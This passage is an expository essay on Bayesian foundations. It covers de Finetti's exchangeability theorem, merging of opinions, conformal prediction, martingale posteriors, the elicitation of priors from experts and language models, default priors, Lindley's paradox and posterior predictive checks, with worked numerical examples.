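Savage's first answer was that people's losses are often similar in form, and that in many estimation problems the loss is nearly proportional to the square of the error. If readers share a posterior and their losses differ only in scale, the same estimate is best for all of them. The argument fails when overestimates hurt some readers more than underestimates, as they might when the estimate is a bridge's safe load.

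A better answer is to publish something that each reader can combine with her own losses. Lindley held that inference should supply posterior probabilities, to which the decision-maker adds her utilities. The inspector could report a 0.6 probability that the batch is good, which serves both buyers. But it doesn't serve a colleague whose prior was 0.5, because he should now put the probability at 0.27. In a 1958 lecture, Savage proposed a remedy, the likelihood function, which he regarded as a universal summary of data. If the inspector reports that the likelihood ratio for "good" against "bad" is 3 to 8, every reader can combine it with her own prior and losses.

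This largely meets Fisher's point, but it does so by conceding part of it, since the inspector no longer chooses her report to suit any particular losses. The answer relies little on the claim that an assertion is also an act. It also depends on readers accepting the same model. In problems with many unknowns, the likelihood for the one that interests them usually depends on the others, and averaging over those requires a prior that readers may not share. Readers with different priors will also disagree about how many of a journal's claims are probably false. An editor who wants to limit how often the journal announces effects that do not exist can set a limit on Type I errors without settling that disagreement.

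## Exchangeability: how personal beliefs yield probability models

A likelihood function comes from a model, such as the assumption that a coin's tosses are independent and share an unknown chance θ of heads. De Finetti did not believe such chances exist, so he had to explain what a prior for θ could describe. He started from a judgement about the observations alone, that their order does not matter. He presented the idea at a mathematical congress in Bologna in 1928.

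### Exchangeable but not independent

A person regards observations as exchangeable if she assigns the same joint probability to their results in any order. For example, if she inspects parts that are each either sound or defective, the probability of a sequence depends only on its length and how many parts are defective.

Independent draws with the same probabilities are exchangeable, but exchangeable observations need not be independent. For the buyer who gives a good batch a prior probability of 0.8, the probability that the first part is defective is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. If it is defective, her probability of a good batch falls to 0.5, and her probability that the second part is defective rises to 0.25. The two results are therefore not independent for her, but they are exchangeable, because "defective, then sound" and "sound, then defective" each have probability 0.12.

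Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, point out that someone who judged the observations independent would learn nothing from the early ones about the later ones. The dependence lies in the buyer's information. She learns something about the batch from one defective part, even though that part does not cause others to be defective.

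Exchangeability is a stronger judgement than it may seem. *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996) quotes de Finetti's example of a series of trials in which success and failure alternate perfectly. Someone who regards the trials as exchangeable must make the same forecast as she would after an irregular series of the same length with as many successes. Most people would expect the alternation to continue, so they did not fully regard the trials as exchangeable.

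### Pólya's urn

An urn devised by the mathematician George Pólya shows how a fixed "unknown chance" can appear where there is none. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each draw, the experimenter returns the ball and adds another of the same colour.

The probability of red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The probability of red, black, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. In general, any sequence of r red and b black balls has probability r! b!/(r + b + 1)!, whatever the order.

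Now suppose someone picks a coin whose chance θ of heads is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of two heads and a tail in a given order is

∫ θ²(1 − θ) dθ = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

Each of the other sequences is also as probable with the coin as with the urn. Each draw changes the contents of the urn, while the coin stays the same, but a person who sees only the results can never tell which of the two produced them.

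### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved that the match between the urn and the coin is no accident. If a person regards an infinite sequence of trials with two possible results as exchangeable, then there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ),

where s is the number of successes among the n results. Her probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn θ from μ and then run independent trials with that chance of success. For Pólya's urn, μ is uniform. For the buyer, if she imagines an endless supply of parts like those in the batch, it puts 0.8 on θ = 0.1 and 0.2 on θ = 0.4.

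Cifarelli and Regazzini give a short proof that goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin. Suppose M of the first N trials succeed, where N is much larger than n. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of these M successes equally probable. The first n trials are therefore like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn with N balls, M of them red. When N is very large, drawing with replacement would give nearly the same probabilities, so a particular sequence with s successes has a probability close to (M/N)ˢ(1 − M/N)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Averaging this over the person's probabilities for M gives the formula, with the distribution of M/N in place of μ.

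It remains to show that the distribution of M/N converges as N grows. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, does this by computing the average of (M/N)ᵏ for each positive integer k. As N grows, this average approaches the probability that the first k trials all succeed, which does not depend on N. The limits of these averages determine a distribution between 0 and 1, so the distribution of M/N has a single limit μ.

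### What the unknown chance is

The theorem lets de Finetti use the ordinary Bayesian model without its usual interpretation. He contrasted tosses of a possibly unfair coin with draws, with replacement, from an urn of unknown composition. A person can open the urn and count the balls, so a prior over its composition is about a fact. He thought no observation of the coin could reveal an "unknown probability" in the same way. Yet most people would judge both series exchangeable, and the same formula describes both. For the coin, he regarded θ and its prior as a summary of how a person would learn from the tosses.

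Someone who believes in physical chances can accept the mathematics but reject this conclusion. She may say she regards the tosses as exchangeable because she thinks the coin has a stable tendency to land heads, so the chance explains the judgement. The theorem does not settle this dispute, but it does show that someone can use the standard model without believing in such chances.

Under the usual axioms, anyone who regards an infinite sequence as exchangeable is certain that the proportion of successes will approach a limit and that her forecasts will approach the same limit. In Pólya's urn, the probability that the next ball is red after r reds in n draws is (r + 1)/(n + 2). After 70 reds in 100 draws it is 71/102, or about 0.696, close to the observed proportion of 0.70. De Finetti used this convergence to explain why frequentists can sensibly estimate a probability by an observed proportion.

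De Finetti accepted only a weaker version. The usual axioms include countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinitely many exclusive events. He did not require this, because he thought nobody could sensibly hold opinions about events that no finite number of observations could settle. Without it, he could still show that, for large n, the proportions after n trials and after any given number of further trials will very probably be close, but he could not conclude that a limit exists.

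These results describe what the person expects and do not guarantee that she will be right. If successes and failures alternate forever, someone who forecasts by the formula for Pólya's urn will keep giving the next success a probability near 0.5. The proportion of successes will settle as she expected, but her forecasts will never improve.

### When forecasts converge

Suppose two inspectors watch the same production line. One starts with a uniform prior and, after r defects in n parts, gives the next part a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) of being defective. The other starts more pessimistic and uses (r + 8)/(n + 10). After 3 defects in 10 parts, their forecasts are 0.33 and 0.55. After 300 in 1,000, they are 0.300 and 0.305.

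The two inspectors' forecasts converge because neither inspector has ruled out what the other thinks possible. The buyer, who is certain that the rate is either 10% or 40%, may never agree with them. No amount of data can lead her to a rate she has excluded, so if the proportion of defects settles at 25%, the inspectors' forecasts approach 0.25 while hers approaches 0.4. After 25 defects in 100 parts, the likelihood already favours 40% over 10% by about 70 to 1.

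In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave a general condition for two people's forecasts to converge, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains. If every event to which one person gives zero probability also has zero probability for the other, then the second person is certain that the first's forecasts of the entire future will come to agree with her own. If they give zero probability to exactly the same events, both are certain that their forecasts will come to agree.

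The condition is strict because it covers the entire future. The buyer is certain that the long-run proportion will be exactly 10% or 40%, and an inspector with a uniform prior gives this event zero probability. If the proportion settles at 40%, both forecasts for the next part still approach 0.4, but the buyer and inspector never agree about whether the long-run proportion is exactly 40%. Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* examines a weaker kind of merging that can hold without Blackwell and Dubins's condition.

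De Finetti thought that rich experience explains why people often come to agree, but added that "discordant opinions are always legitimate". His explanation is a modest defence against the charge that personal probability is arbitrary, because it applies to scientists who share a model and have plenty of data, but not to those who disagree about which observations are exchangeable.

### Finite sequences

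The theorem requires a sequence that could continue for ever. Suppose someone draws both balls, without replacement, from an urn holding one red and one black. Red then black is as likely as black then red, so the draws are exchangeable. If they were a mixture of independent draws, each with probability θ of red, the probability of two reds would be the average of θ². Two reds are impossible, so that average would be zero and θ would have to be 0 for certain. But two blacks are also impossible, so θ would have to be 1 as well, which is a contradiction. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, credit this example to the statistician Persi Diaconis.

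In a mixture of independent draws, drawing a red ball never makes another red ball less probable. Drawing one without replacement from an urn with known contents always does, but the effect is small if the urn is large. Diaconis and David Freedman measured it in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). If n observations are exchangeable and each has c possible values, some mixture of independent draws gives every event concerning the first k observations a probability within ck/n of its original value. A second bound, k(k − 1)/(2n), holds however many values are possible.

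For 10 parts from a batch of 1,000, with each part sound or defective, the bound ck/n is 0.02, so the buyer introduces little error by treating her inspections as independent given an unknown defect rate. For the urn with two balls, the other bound is 0.5, and no mixture comes closer than that, because any coin, fair or biased, has at least an even chance of landing the same way twice, while the urn never gives the same colour twice.

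A person can also reason directly about a finite population instead of an infinite sequence. *Exchangeability, the ‘Histogram Theorem’, and population inference* (Rougier, 2015) derives ways to predict an unsampled member of a population from exchangeability and one further condition, ignorability. Ignorability roughly means that the way the sample was chosen carries no information about the outcomes.

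### What the theorem does not supply

In 1955, Edwin Hewitt and Savage extended the theorem from two-valued data to a very wide class of observations. In their proof, the exchangeable distributions form a convex set whose extreme points are the distributions of independent, identically distributed observations, so every exchangeable distribution is a mixture of these. But for measurements such as weights, the mixture runs over all possible distributions of a weight instead of over the values of a single number θ. Diaconis remarked that most people find it hard to put a meaningful prior on so large a space.

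Further judgements can narrow the range of possible models. If a person thinks that the joint probability density of any number of measurement errors depends only on the sum of their squares, her model must be a mixture of normal distributions with mean zero and different standard deviations. She has derived a familiar model from an opinion about observations, but the opinion is demanding, and few scientists who assume normal errors have considered whether they hold it.

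The theorem proves that any exchangeable opinion contains a prior, but it does not specify that prior either. Forecasts can sometimes identify it. As Fortini and Petrone explain, if a person's forecast for the next trial is always a linear function of the observed proportion, her prior belongs to the beta family, which includes the uniform distribution. She could therefore choose a prior by deciding how quickly her forecasts should respond to data.

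The theorem also doesn't determine whether a person should regard the observations as exchangeable. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, treated even randomness as a personal judgement. In his account, a draw from an urn is random for a person if she does not care which ball's number wins her a prize. Someone who knows that the heavier balls sink may care which number wins, so the draw may not be random for her.

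### Groups that are alike

Barlow wrote in 1992 that de Finetti's overall influence was "still minimal" and suggested that de Finetti's difficult writing was one reason. Exchangeability has nevertheless spread in several forms, some of which have little to do with personal belief.

Hierarchical models follow de Finetti's original idea most closely. He noted in 1937 that a person may regard observations as exchangeable within groups but not between them. For example, she may care which hospital a patient attended but not about the order of patients within each hospital. Each hospital then has its own unknown success rate. If she has no reason to distinguish the hospitals, she can regard their rates as exchangeable too and treat them as draws from a common distribution, which she estimates using data from all the hospitals. Lindley and Adrian Smith used this argument in 1972 to justify a broad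 class of models.

Suppose the common distribution carries as much information about a new hospital as 16 successes in 20 patients would. A hospital with 5 successes in 10 patients then gets an estimate of 21/30 = 0.70, while one with 500 in 1,000 gets 516/1,020 = 0.51. The small hospital's estimate moves two-thirds of the way from its observed rate of 0.50 to the average of 0.80, much as the James–Stein estimator shrinks noisy readings. If she learns that the small hospital treats the sickest patients, the rates are no longer exchangeable for her, and she should change the model.

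Hierarchical models are now widely used, but this is weak evidence that statisticians have adopted de Finetti's view. A frequentist can fit nearly the same model, call it a random-effects model, and regard the common distribution as a fact about a population of hospitals.

### Exchangeability without a prior

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses exchangeability to put error limits on any model's predictions. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how long patients will stay. The hospital applies the model to 99 patients whose data were not used to build it, and ranks the errors by size. For a new patient, it reports the model's prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest error.

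If the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Ignoring ties, it therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the interval contains the patient's actual stay. The argument requires no prior and holds even if the model is badly wrong, although a bad model gives wide intervals. The argument uses only 100 exchangeable errors, so it does not need de Finetti's theorem or an infinite sequence.

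The 95% is an average over all patients. If 80% of patients are easy to predict and their intervals always succeed, the intervals for the other 20% could fail a quarter of the time. The guarantee also no longer holds if new patients differ from the old ones, for instance because the hospital has opened a new ward. Statisticians have extended the method to cases where they know how the probabilities have shifted. *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) studies a matching extension of de Finetti's theorem, in which known weights may differ between observations. For data with two values, the theorem still holds if the ratios of the smaller weight to the larger add up to infinity over all observations. It fails if the weights become lopsided so quickly that this sum is finite.

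Gavalakis and colleagues attribute part of the recent revival of interest in exchangeability to conformal prediction. But most users of conformal prediction apply de Finetti's concept in a frequentist way, treating exchangeability as an assumption about how the data arise and valuing the method for its long-run error rate.

### Starting from forecasts

Martingale posteriors, due to Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker, are closer to his programme. Instead of a prior, the statistician starts with a rule for forecasting the next observation. She simulates an observation from her forecast, adds it to the data, updates the forecast and continues until she has a very long series. From that series she computes the quantity she wants, such as the proportion of successes. She repeats the whole procedure many times, and the spread of the answers represents her uncertainty.

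Suppose she has seen 7 red balls in 10 draws and uses Pólya's rule. Her simulations continue the urn from 8 red and 4 black balls. The long-run proportions of red average 2/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Their distribution is exactly the posterior from a uniform prior, so in this case she gets the ordinary Bayesian answer without writing down a prior.

The method also works with forecasting rules that are not exchangeable, provided they have the martingale property, which means that the current forecast equals the probability-weighted average of the possible next forecasts. In the urn, the probability of red is 8/12 now and will be either 9/13 or 8/13 after the next draw, and the weighted average of these is 8/12. Fortini and Petrone explain that this property is enough to make the forecasts converge, and that observations far into the future are then approximately exchangeable.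 They use this idea to quantify uncertainty for prediction algorithms that have no explicit likelihood or prior. A statistician could in principle take her forecasts from a neural network that approximates Bayesian prediction.

A rule with the martingale property can still imply strange beliefs. Suppose a forecaster always moves her probability of success one tenth of the way toward 1 after a success and toward 0 after a failure. The rule has the martingale property because the average of her next forecast equals her current one. Starting from 0.5, she reaches 0.495 after a success and then a failure, but 0.505 after the same results in the opposite order. If she simulates far enough ahead, every series ends in almost unbroken success or almost unbroken failure. She has in effect adopted a prior that allows only long-run proportions of 0 and 1, which she might have rejected at once if she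 had seen it.

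## Priors and utilities: why they are rarely elicited

According to de Finetti and Savage, a coherent person has a prior and a utility function, but someone still has to find out what they are. The direct method is elicitation, in which an analyst questions an expert and turns her answers into numbers. Statisticians seldom do this. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) report in *Prior knowledge elicitation* that only a tiny fraction of the people who regularly apply probabilistic models actively use elicitation tools.

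### An elicitation session

*elicito* (2025), a paper about an elicitation tool, follows a 2005 review that divides elicitation into four stages. The analyst chooses an expert and the quantities to ask about, questions the expert, fits a distribution to the answers, and checks with the expert that the distribution represents her opinion.

Suppose an engineer knows a new supplier's factory, and an analyst wants her prior for the share of its parts that are defective. He asks for a value that the true share is equally likely to be above or below, and she says 20%. He then asks her to split the ranges below and above 20% into two equally probable parts each, and she splits them at 13% and 28%. A beta distribution with parameters 3 and 11 has almost exactly these quartiles, so he adopts it provisionally.

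For feedback, he tells her what this distribution implies. It gives a 6% chance that more than 40% of the parts are defective. If she found 5 defective parts among the first 10, her probability that the next one is defective would rise from 21% to 33%. If either figure looks wrong to her, she revises her answers and he fits the distribution again.

Her three answers leave much of the prior unspecified. A normal distribution for the log-odds fits them nearly as well, but makes a share above 60% about three times as probable. The statistician James Berger, a leading defender of default priors, warns in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (2004) that elicitation typically yields only a few features of a prior, and that analysts choose the rest for convenience.

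People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In a 1969 experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were almost certain contained the answers to factual questions, and more than 40% of the answers fell outside them. Training helped but did not eliminate the problem. Weather forecasters do much better when they state the probability of rain, perhaps because they learn the outcome within a day. An expert on a new drug or an untried machine seldom gets feedback that quickly.

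### Two hundred and thirty numbers

The engineer's session produced a prior for one quantity. A normal prior for 20 related quantities needs 20 means, 20 variances and 190 covariances, or 230 numbers, and utilities must be elicited separately. The expert also cannot choose all of these numbers freely. If she gives the first and second quantities a correlation of 0.9, and the second and third a correlation of 0.9, the first and third must have a correlation of at least 0.62. If she regards all 20 as exchangeable, she needs only a common mean, variance and correlation, but most experts know too much about how the quantities differ to regard them that way.

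Berger describes a study of car fuel economy with roughly 3,000 parameters. Some had effectively no data, so his team questioned engineers who knew statistics well. This was enormously difficult and expensive. At first the engineers gave ranges so narrow that one engineer's prior almost never overlapped another's, and some were confused about what a positive correlation meant. Although this was one of the largest elicitations Berger had seen, the team still used default priors for the vast majority of the parameters. He thought the experts' time was better spent improving the model.

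Lindley conceded in 1990 that the most important objection to the Bayesian view "rightly says that probabilities are hard to assess". He replied that the likelihood is hard to assess too, since statisticians often assume normal errors merely for convenience. He also compared measuring beliefs to map-making. Surveyors could not measure angles and distances well until some 2,000 years after Euclid, and Lindley thought statisticians likewise had the theory but still lacked the instruments. The comparison explains why a sound theory might go unused, but it works only if a person has a definite probability to measure, which critics of the completeness axiom deny.

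Mikkola and colleagues attribute the rarity of elicitation about equally to the methods, the software and a lack of convincing success stories. Most methods work only for particular models, and popular modeling programs don't let users open an elicitation tool from inside them. A fair test of a tool would require experts to spend weeks on realistic problems. Mikkola and colleagues admit that not all their claims have direct evidence and that they relied partly on their experience with users. Software can shorten the analyst's work. *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (2024), for example, uses machine learning to turn an expert's answers into a joint prior, but the expert still has to supply them.

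### Priors by rule

Most Bayesians therefore use default priors. The oldest default treats all values of a parameter as equally probable, but the result depends on how the parameter is expressed. If all values of a defect rate θ are equally probable, the chance that θ is below 0.1 is 10%, but if all values of θ² are equally probable, that chance is 1%.

The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys found a rule that avoids this. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood. For one part, the slope is 1/θ if the part is defective and −1/(1 − θ) if it is sound. The information is therefore

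θ · 1/θ² + (1 − θ) · 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/(θ(1 − θ)),

and the prior is proportional to θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2). On another scale, the slopes change by exactly the factor needed to give the same probabilities. After one defect in 10 parts, the estimate of θ is 1.5/11, or 0.14.

Jeffreys's prior can work well even by frequentist standards. The psychiatrist Mossman asked Berger for an interval for the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease. That probability depends on three unknown proportions: how common the disease is, and how often people with and without it test positive. Berger told him to draw each proportion from its posterior under Jeffreys's prior, compute the probability by Bayes' theorem, repeat this 10,000 times and keep the middle 95% of the results. In simulations with samples of 20, these intervals missed the true probability 4.7% to 5.6% of the time, compared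 with 0.2% to 4.4% for a standard method based on log-odds. Mossman programmed Berger's method in a spreadsheet within a few hours.

In 1979 José-Miguel Bernardo proposed reference priors, which maximize the expected information from a very large experiment. They usually agree with Jeffreys's rule when the model has one parameter, but when it has several, the statistician must say which one interests her most, and the prior depends on her answer.

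The American statistician Andrew Gelman took a middle position. In *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (2006), a blog post on Berger's paper, he favoured weakly informative priors and wanted statisticians to check the resulting models. These priors are vague but have a total probability of one, and they exclude absurd values without requiring a detailed opinion. The scale of a prior matters here too. A normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1,000 for the log-odds of a defect gives a probability of over 99% to defect rates below 1% or above 99%, although it appears to assume little. With a standard deviation of 1.5, nearly all the probability lies between those limits.

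### The price in coherence

A prior chosen by rule may express nobody's beliefs. Many default priors, such as a flat prior for a normal mean, are also improper, meaning that they integrate to infinity. The posterior is usually proper, but someone who bets according to it can still lose money.

Suppose a statistician takes one reading x from a normal distribution with standard deviation one and uses a flat prior for its mean. Whatever x is, she gives a probability of 1/2 to the mean being below x. An opponent bets at even odds that the mean is below x, but only when x is positive. He wins 59% of these bets if the mean is 1, all of them if it is zero or negative, and more than half whatever the mean is. Berger replies that requiring probabilities to withstand such betting is too strict for reports meant to communicate information. A scientist who publishes an interval has not offered to bet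 on it, but accepting this reply means abandoning the argument de Finetti used to justify probabilities.

Some improper priors also lead to improper posteriors. Suppose hospitals' success rates vary around an average with variance τ², and the prior for τ² is proportional to 1/τ². The prior's integral near zero is infinite, and so is the posterior's, because the data can never exclude the possibility that the hospitals are all alike. Berger points out that replacing the prior with a proper one of nearly the same shape only hides the problem, because the posterior then concentrates near zero and may wrongly suggest that the hospitals hardly differ. This is a problem with carelessly chosen vague proper priors, but not with a weakly informative prior that avoids this concentration.

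The prior that Jeffreys's rule gives also depends on the design of the experiment. For the coin that gave 9 heads and 3 tails, the statistician's estimate of the chance of heads is 0.73 if she planned 12 tosses and 0.76 if she planned to stop at the third tail. This violates the likelihood principle. Berger accepts such violations for the sake of objectivity and says they tend to be extremely minor in practice.

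Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described a further problem in 1973, the marginalization paradox, which never arises with proper priors. Berger's example concerns the correlation ρ between two normal measurements. With one highly recommended prior for all five parameters, the posterior for ρ depends on the data only through the sample correlation r, and the distribution of r depends only on ρ. A colleague who knows only r should therefore be able to reach the same posterior from some prior for ρ alone, but no such prior exists. The posterior's intervals for ρ nevertheless have exactly the right frequentist error rate.

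Berger's best reply is that elicited priors are also incoherent in practice. An analyst who has three hours with an expert will almost certainly get one prior for ρ by asking about all five parameters and a different one by asking only about ρ. This weakens the case for elicitation, but the expert can correct her inconsistencies when the analyst points them out, while a formal rule for choosing priors may require them.

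### Lindley's paradox

Default priors cause the most trouble in tests of whether a parameter is exactly zero. The dispute over 10,000 readings at the 1959 London meeting was an example of what statisticians now call Lindley's paradox, after a 1957 paper by Dennis Lindley.

Suppose n readings with a standard deviation of one have an average that is z standard errors from zero. One hypothesis is that the true mean is zero. The other gives the mean a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor is the probability density of the average under the first hypothesis divided by its density under the second:

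B = √(1 + nτ²) · exp(−z²nτ² / (2(1 + nτ²))).

Suppose 10,000 readings with a standard deviation of 1 have an average of 0.0196, so that z = 1.96 and the p-value for a true mean of zero is 0.05. Suppose also that the prior for the mean under the alternative is normal and centred at zero, with standard deviation τ = 1, the same as the spread of a single reading. The density of the observed average is then 5.84 if the true mean is zero and 0.40 under the alternative, so the data favour zero by about 15 to 1, although a significance test at the 5% level would barely reject it.

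| Readings (z = 1.96 throughout) | Bayes factor for zero, τ = 1 | Bayes factor for zero, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 146 |

A vague prior can strongly affect the result of a test, even when it barely affects estimation. With 10,000 readings, and assuming the mean is not zero, the posterior is practically the same whether the prior standard deviation τ is 1 or 10, but the Bayes factor for testing whether the mean is zero changes tenfold. A flat improper prior gives no definite Bayes factor, because its height is arbitrary. Berger concedes that in most testing problems statisticians can hope only for agreed conventions.

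The paradox also counts against a fixed 5% significance level. Whatever the prior for the mean, a result with z = 1.96 favours a nonzero mean by at most 6.8 to 1. With τ = 1, the Bayes factor favours a nonzero mean only when z exceeds 2.2 for 100 readings and 3.0 for 10,000. Lindley complained that statisticians who admit the significance level should change with the sample size do not say how. His own answer requires a prior for the size of the effect, and in this problem the result depends too much on that prior to use a default.

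### Berger and Goldstein

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published the final version of Berger's paper alongside a defence of subjective analysis by the statistician Michael Goldstein. Berger thought a completely coherent objective method was unattainable. But he argued that scientists and regulators want an appearance of objectivity from statistics, and that most people who analyse data are not statisticians and cannot be expected to elicit priors.

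Goldstein gave examples of successful subjective analyses and argued that, for some of them, no other approach would have worked. He had also developed Bayes linear analysis, in which experts state only means, variances and covariances. This still takes 230 numbers for 20 quantities, but it doesn't require a normal distribution. Replying to the discussion in *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, Goldstein (2006) praised Berger's overview and acknowledged its emphasis on practical advantages for statisticians, whose job is already hard.

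The commentators were harsher. O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", though he said the dramatic language was deliberate. Fienberg, in *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, thought only one of the two positions was a school of thought and called the search for the objective prior fruitless. Kadane (2006), in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, noted that Berger himself called subjective analysis "indispensable". Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, expected the two men to reach similar conclusions from the same data.

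In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Berger disagreed with little in Goldstein's paper and warned that his own stated position was perhaps more extreme than what he believed. The two seem to have differed mainly about how often elicitation is worth the effort, a question that neither axioms nor a few successful examples can settle.

Statisticians remained reluctant to use prior information after the debate ended, even though faster computation has made Bayesian methods much easier to use. In 2025 Gelman described a "Bayesian cringe", a feeling that one must apologize for using such information. He included himself, since his own textbooks often use flat priors that lead to results he would not really believe.

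### Asking a language model

Researchers have recently tried eliciting priors from large language models, which are trained on much of the published literature and answer within seconds. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked three models for priors on the causes of heart disease and the strength of concrete. All three got the direction of every effect right. The researchers also measured how far each prior lay from estimates based on the data alone. Many of the more informative priors were too narrow, although for heart disease all three models expressed more confidence in these than in the vaguer priors they also suggested. The test is imperfect because a prior is not wrong merely because it disagrees with one dataset, as the researchers acknowledge.

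Other researchers test whether a language model's stated beliefs match its behaviour. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes how to fit linear models to a language model's direct predictions and compare the result with its stated priors. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) inferred GPT-4's priors without asking it to state them. They gave it a small problem, used its answer to generate the next problem, and repeated this until the answers behaved like draws from its prior. The results broadly resembled priors that psychologists had obtained from people in the same way.

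*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) is the most demanding test so far of whether the priors improve predictions. It compares them with strong default methods on small samples. To rule out memorized data, it includes New York house sales recorded after the models' training ended. With 20 sales, the elicited prior reduced prediction error by 5.8%, but with 100 the advantage was gone. On 18 other problems, elicited priors clearly helped in six and did substantial harm in four. Most of these results come from one small, fast model, so stronger models may do better.

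Zou and Liu also found that the models' 95% ranges contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem. Errors were almost the same across repeated answers, rewordings and vendors, so an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. An analyst who treats those answers as coming from 20 independent experts will be far too confident.

These priors take little effort to obtain, but they are not elicited in de Finetti's sense unless the scientist reads them and adopts them as her own. Otherwise they are more like default priors that contain information about the subject.

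### Why utilities vanished more completely

An analyst can elicit utilities much as he elicits probabilities. In the standard method, which Lindley describes, a person compares a consequence with a gamble between the best and worst possible outcomes. The utility of the consequence is the chance of the best outcome at which she is indifferent between the consequence and the gamble. Yet Lindley observed in 1990 that statisticians had paid "scant attention to utility".

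Utilities are elicited even less often than priors, most likely because Bayes' theorem requires a prior but not a utility. A program cannot compute a posterior without a prior, so its developers must at least choose a default. But it can stop at the posterior without anyone noticing that a loss function is missing. Some Bayesians, including Lindley, encouraged this omission by leaving utilities to the decision maker. Berger distinguishes four meanings of objective Bayesian analysis without mentioning a loss function in any of them.

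Data can often make up for a poor prior but not for a missing utility. Even if the buyer knew that exactly 15% of a batch was defective, she would still need to know her losses to decide whether to accept it.

Statisticians often adopt a utility without saying so. Someone who summarizes a posterior by its mean, for example, has chosen the best estimate for squared-error loss. Suppose the engineer has to name a single defect rate so that the buyer can order spare parts, and each missing part costs nine times as much as each surplus one. The mean of her distribution is 21%, but her expected loss is lowest if she names the 90th percentile, 36%. If she reported the mean, the error would come from using the wrong loss function, and a more careful choice of prior would not correct it.

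## Checking and revising models in Bayesian work

Someone who sets a prior only for the parameters of a model takes the model itself for granted. A strictly coherent person cannot do this, because she needs a prior over every model she might ever come to hold. She may change her opinions only by conditioning, which means applying Bayes' theorem to what she observes, so a model that starts with zero probability keeps it whatever the data. Many applied Bayesians instead fit a model, look for ways in which it fails to match the data, and replace it with one to which they had given no probability beforehand.

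### Fitting, checking and replacing

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi 2010, published in a journal in 2013) gives an example from Gelman's research with colleagues on how income affects voting in each American state. Their first model let some states be more Republican than others but gave income the same effect everywhere. They saw that this was wrong when they plotted the survey averages against the fitted curves. They then let the effect of income vary by state too, and found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election the second model also failed, especially for separate ethnic groups, and they expanded it again.

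The researchers never computed the probability that any of these models was true. They used Bayes' theorem within each model to estimate effects in states with few respondents. They moved from one model to the next because of what they saw in the graphs.

### A posterior predictive check

The standard Bayesian method for finding such failures is the posterior predictive check:

1. Fit the model to obtain a posterior for its parameters.
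2. Choose a number T that measures a feature of the data the model might get wrong.
3. Draw parameter values from the posterior.
4. Use them to simulate a replicated data set as large as the real one, and compute T for it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and compare the simulated values of T with the real one.

Statisticians can compare the real data with replications simulated from the fitted model by graphing both, or they can compute the share of replications at least as extreme as the real data, which is the posterior predictive p-value.

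Suppose a forecaster records 5 dry days, then 6 wet, 5 dry and 4 wet. Her model treats the days as independent, with an unknown chance of rain and a uniform prior. Since 10 of the 20 days were wet, her posterior centres on 0.5. Weather tends to persist, so she takes T to be the number of switches between wet and dry, which is 3 in her data. The replicated sequences average about 9 switches, and only 0.8% have 3 or fewer, so the model fails to reproduce the long runs in her data.

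She could replace it with a model in which the weather switches from one day to the next with an unknown chance, the same in both directions. With a uniform prior on that chance, 3 switches in 19 opportunities give an estimate of 4/21, or 0.19. Since the last day was wet, her probability of rain tomorrow rises from 0.50 to 0.81.

She would have found nothing wrong if she had counted wet days instead of switches, because she had already fitted the chance of rain to that count. Even if all 20 days had been wet, 51% of the replicated sequences would have been wet every day.

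### From Box to Gelman and Shalizi

In a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks*, the British statistician George Box argued in 1980 that statisticians need both frequentist sampling theory, to criticize a model, and Bayes' theorem, to estimate its parameters on the assumption that the model is adequate. His check compared the data with what the model and prior predict before any data arrive. In the rain example this check finds nothing wrong, since 23% of sequences simulated from the prior have 3 switches or fewer. The uniform prior allows for climates where it rains almost always or almost never, and few switches are normal in those climates. In 1984 Donald Rubin proposed simulating from the posterior, which in this example has practically ruled out such climates.

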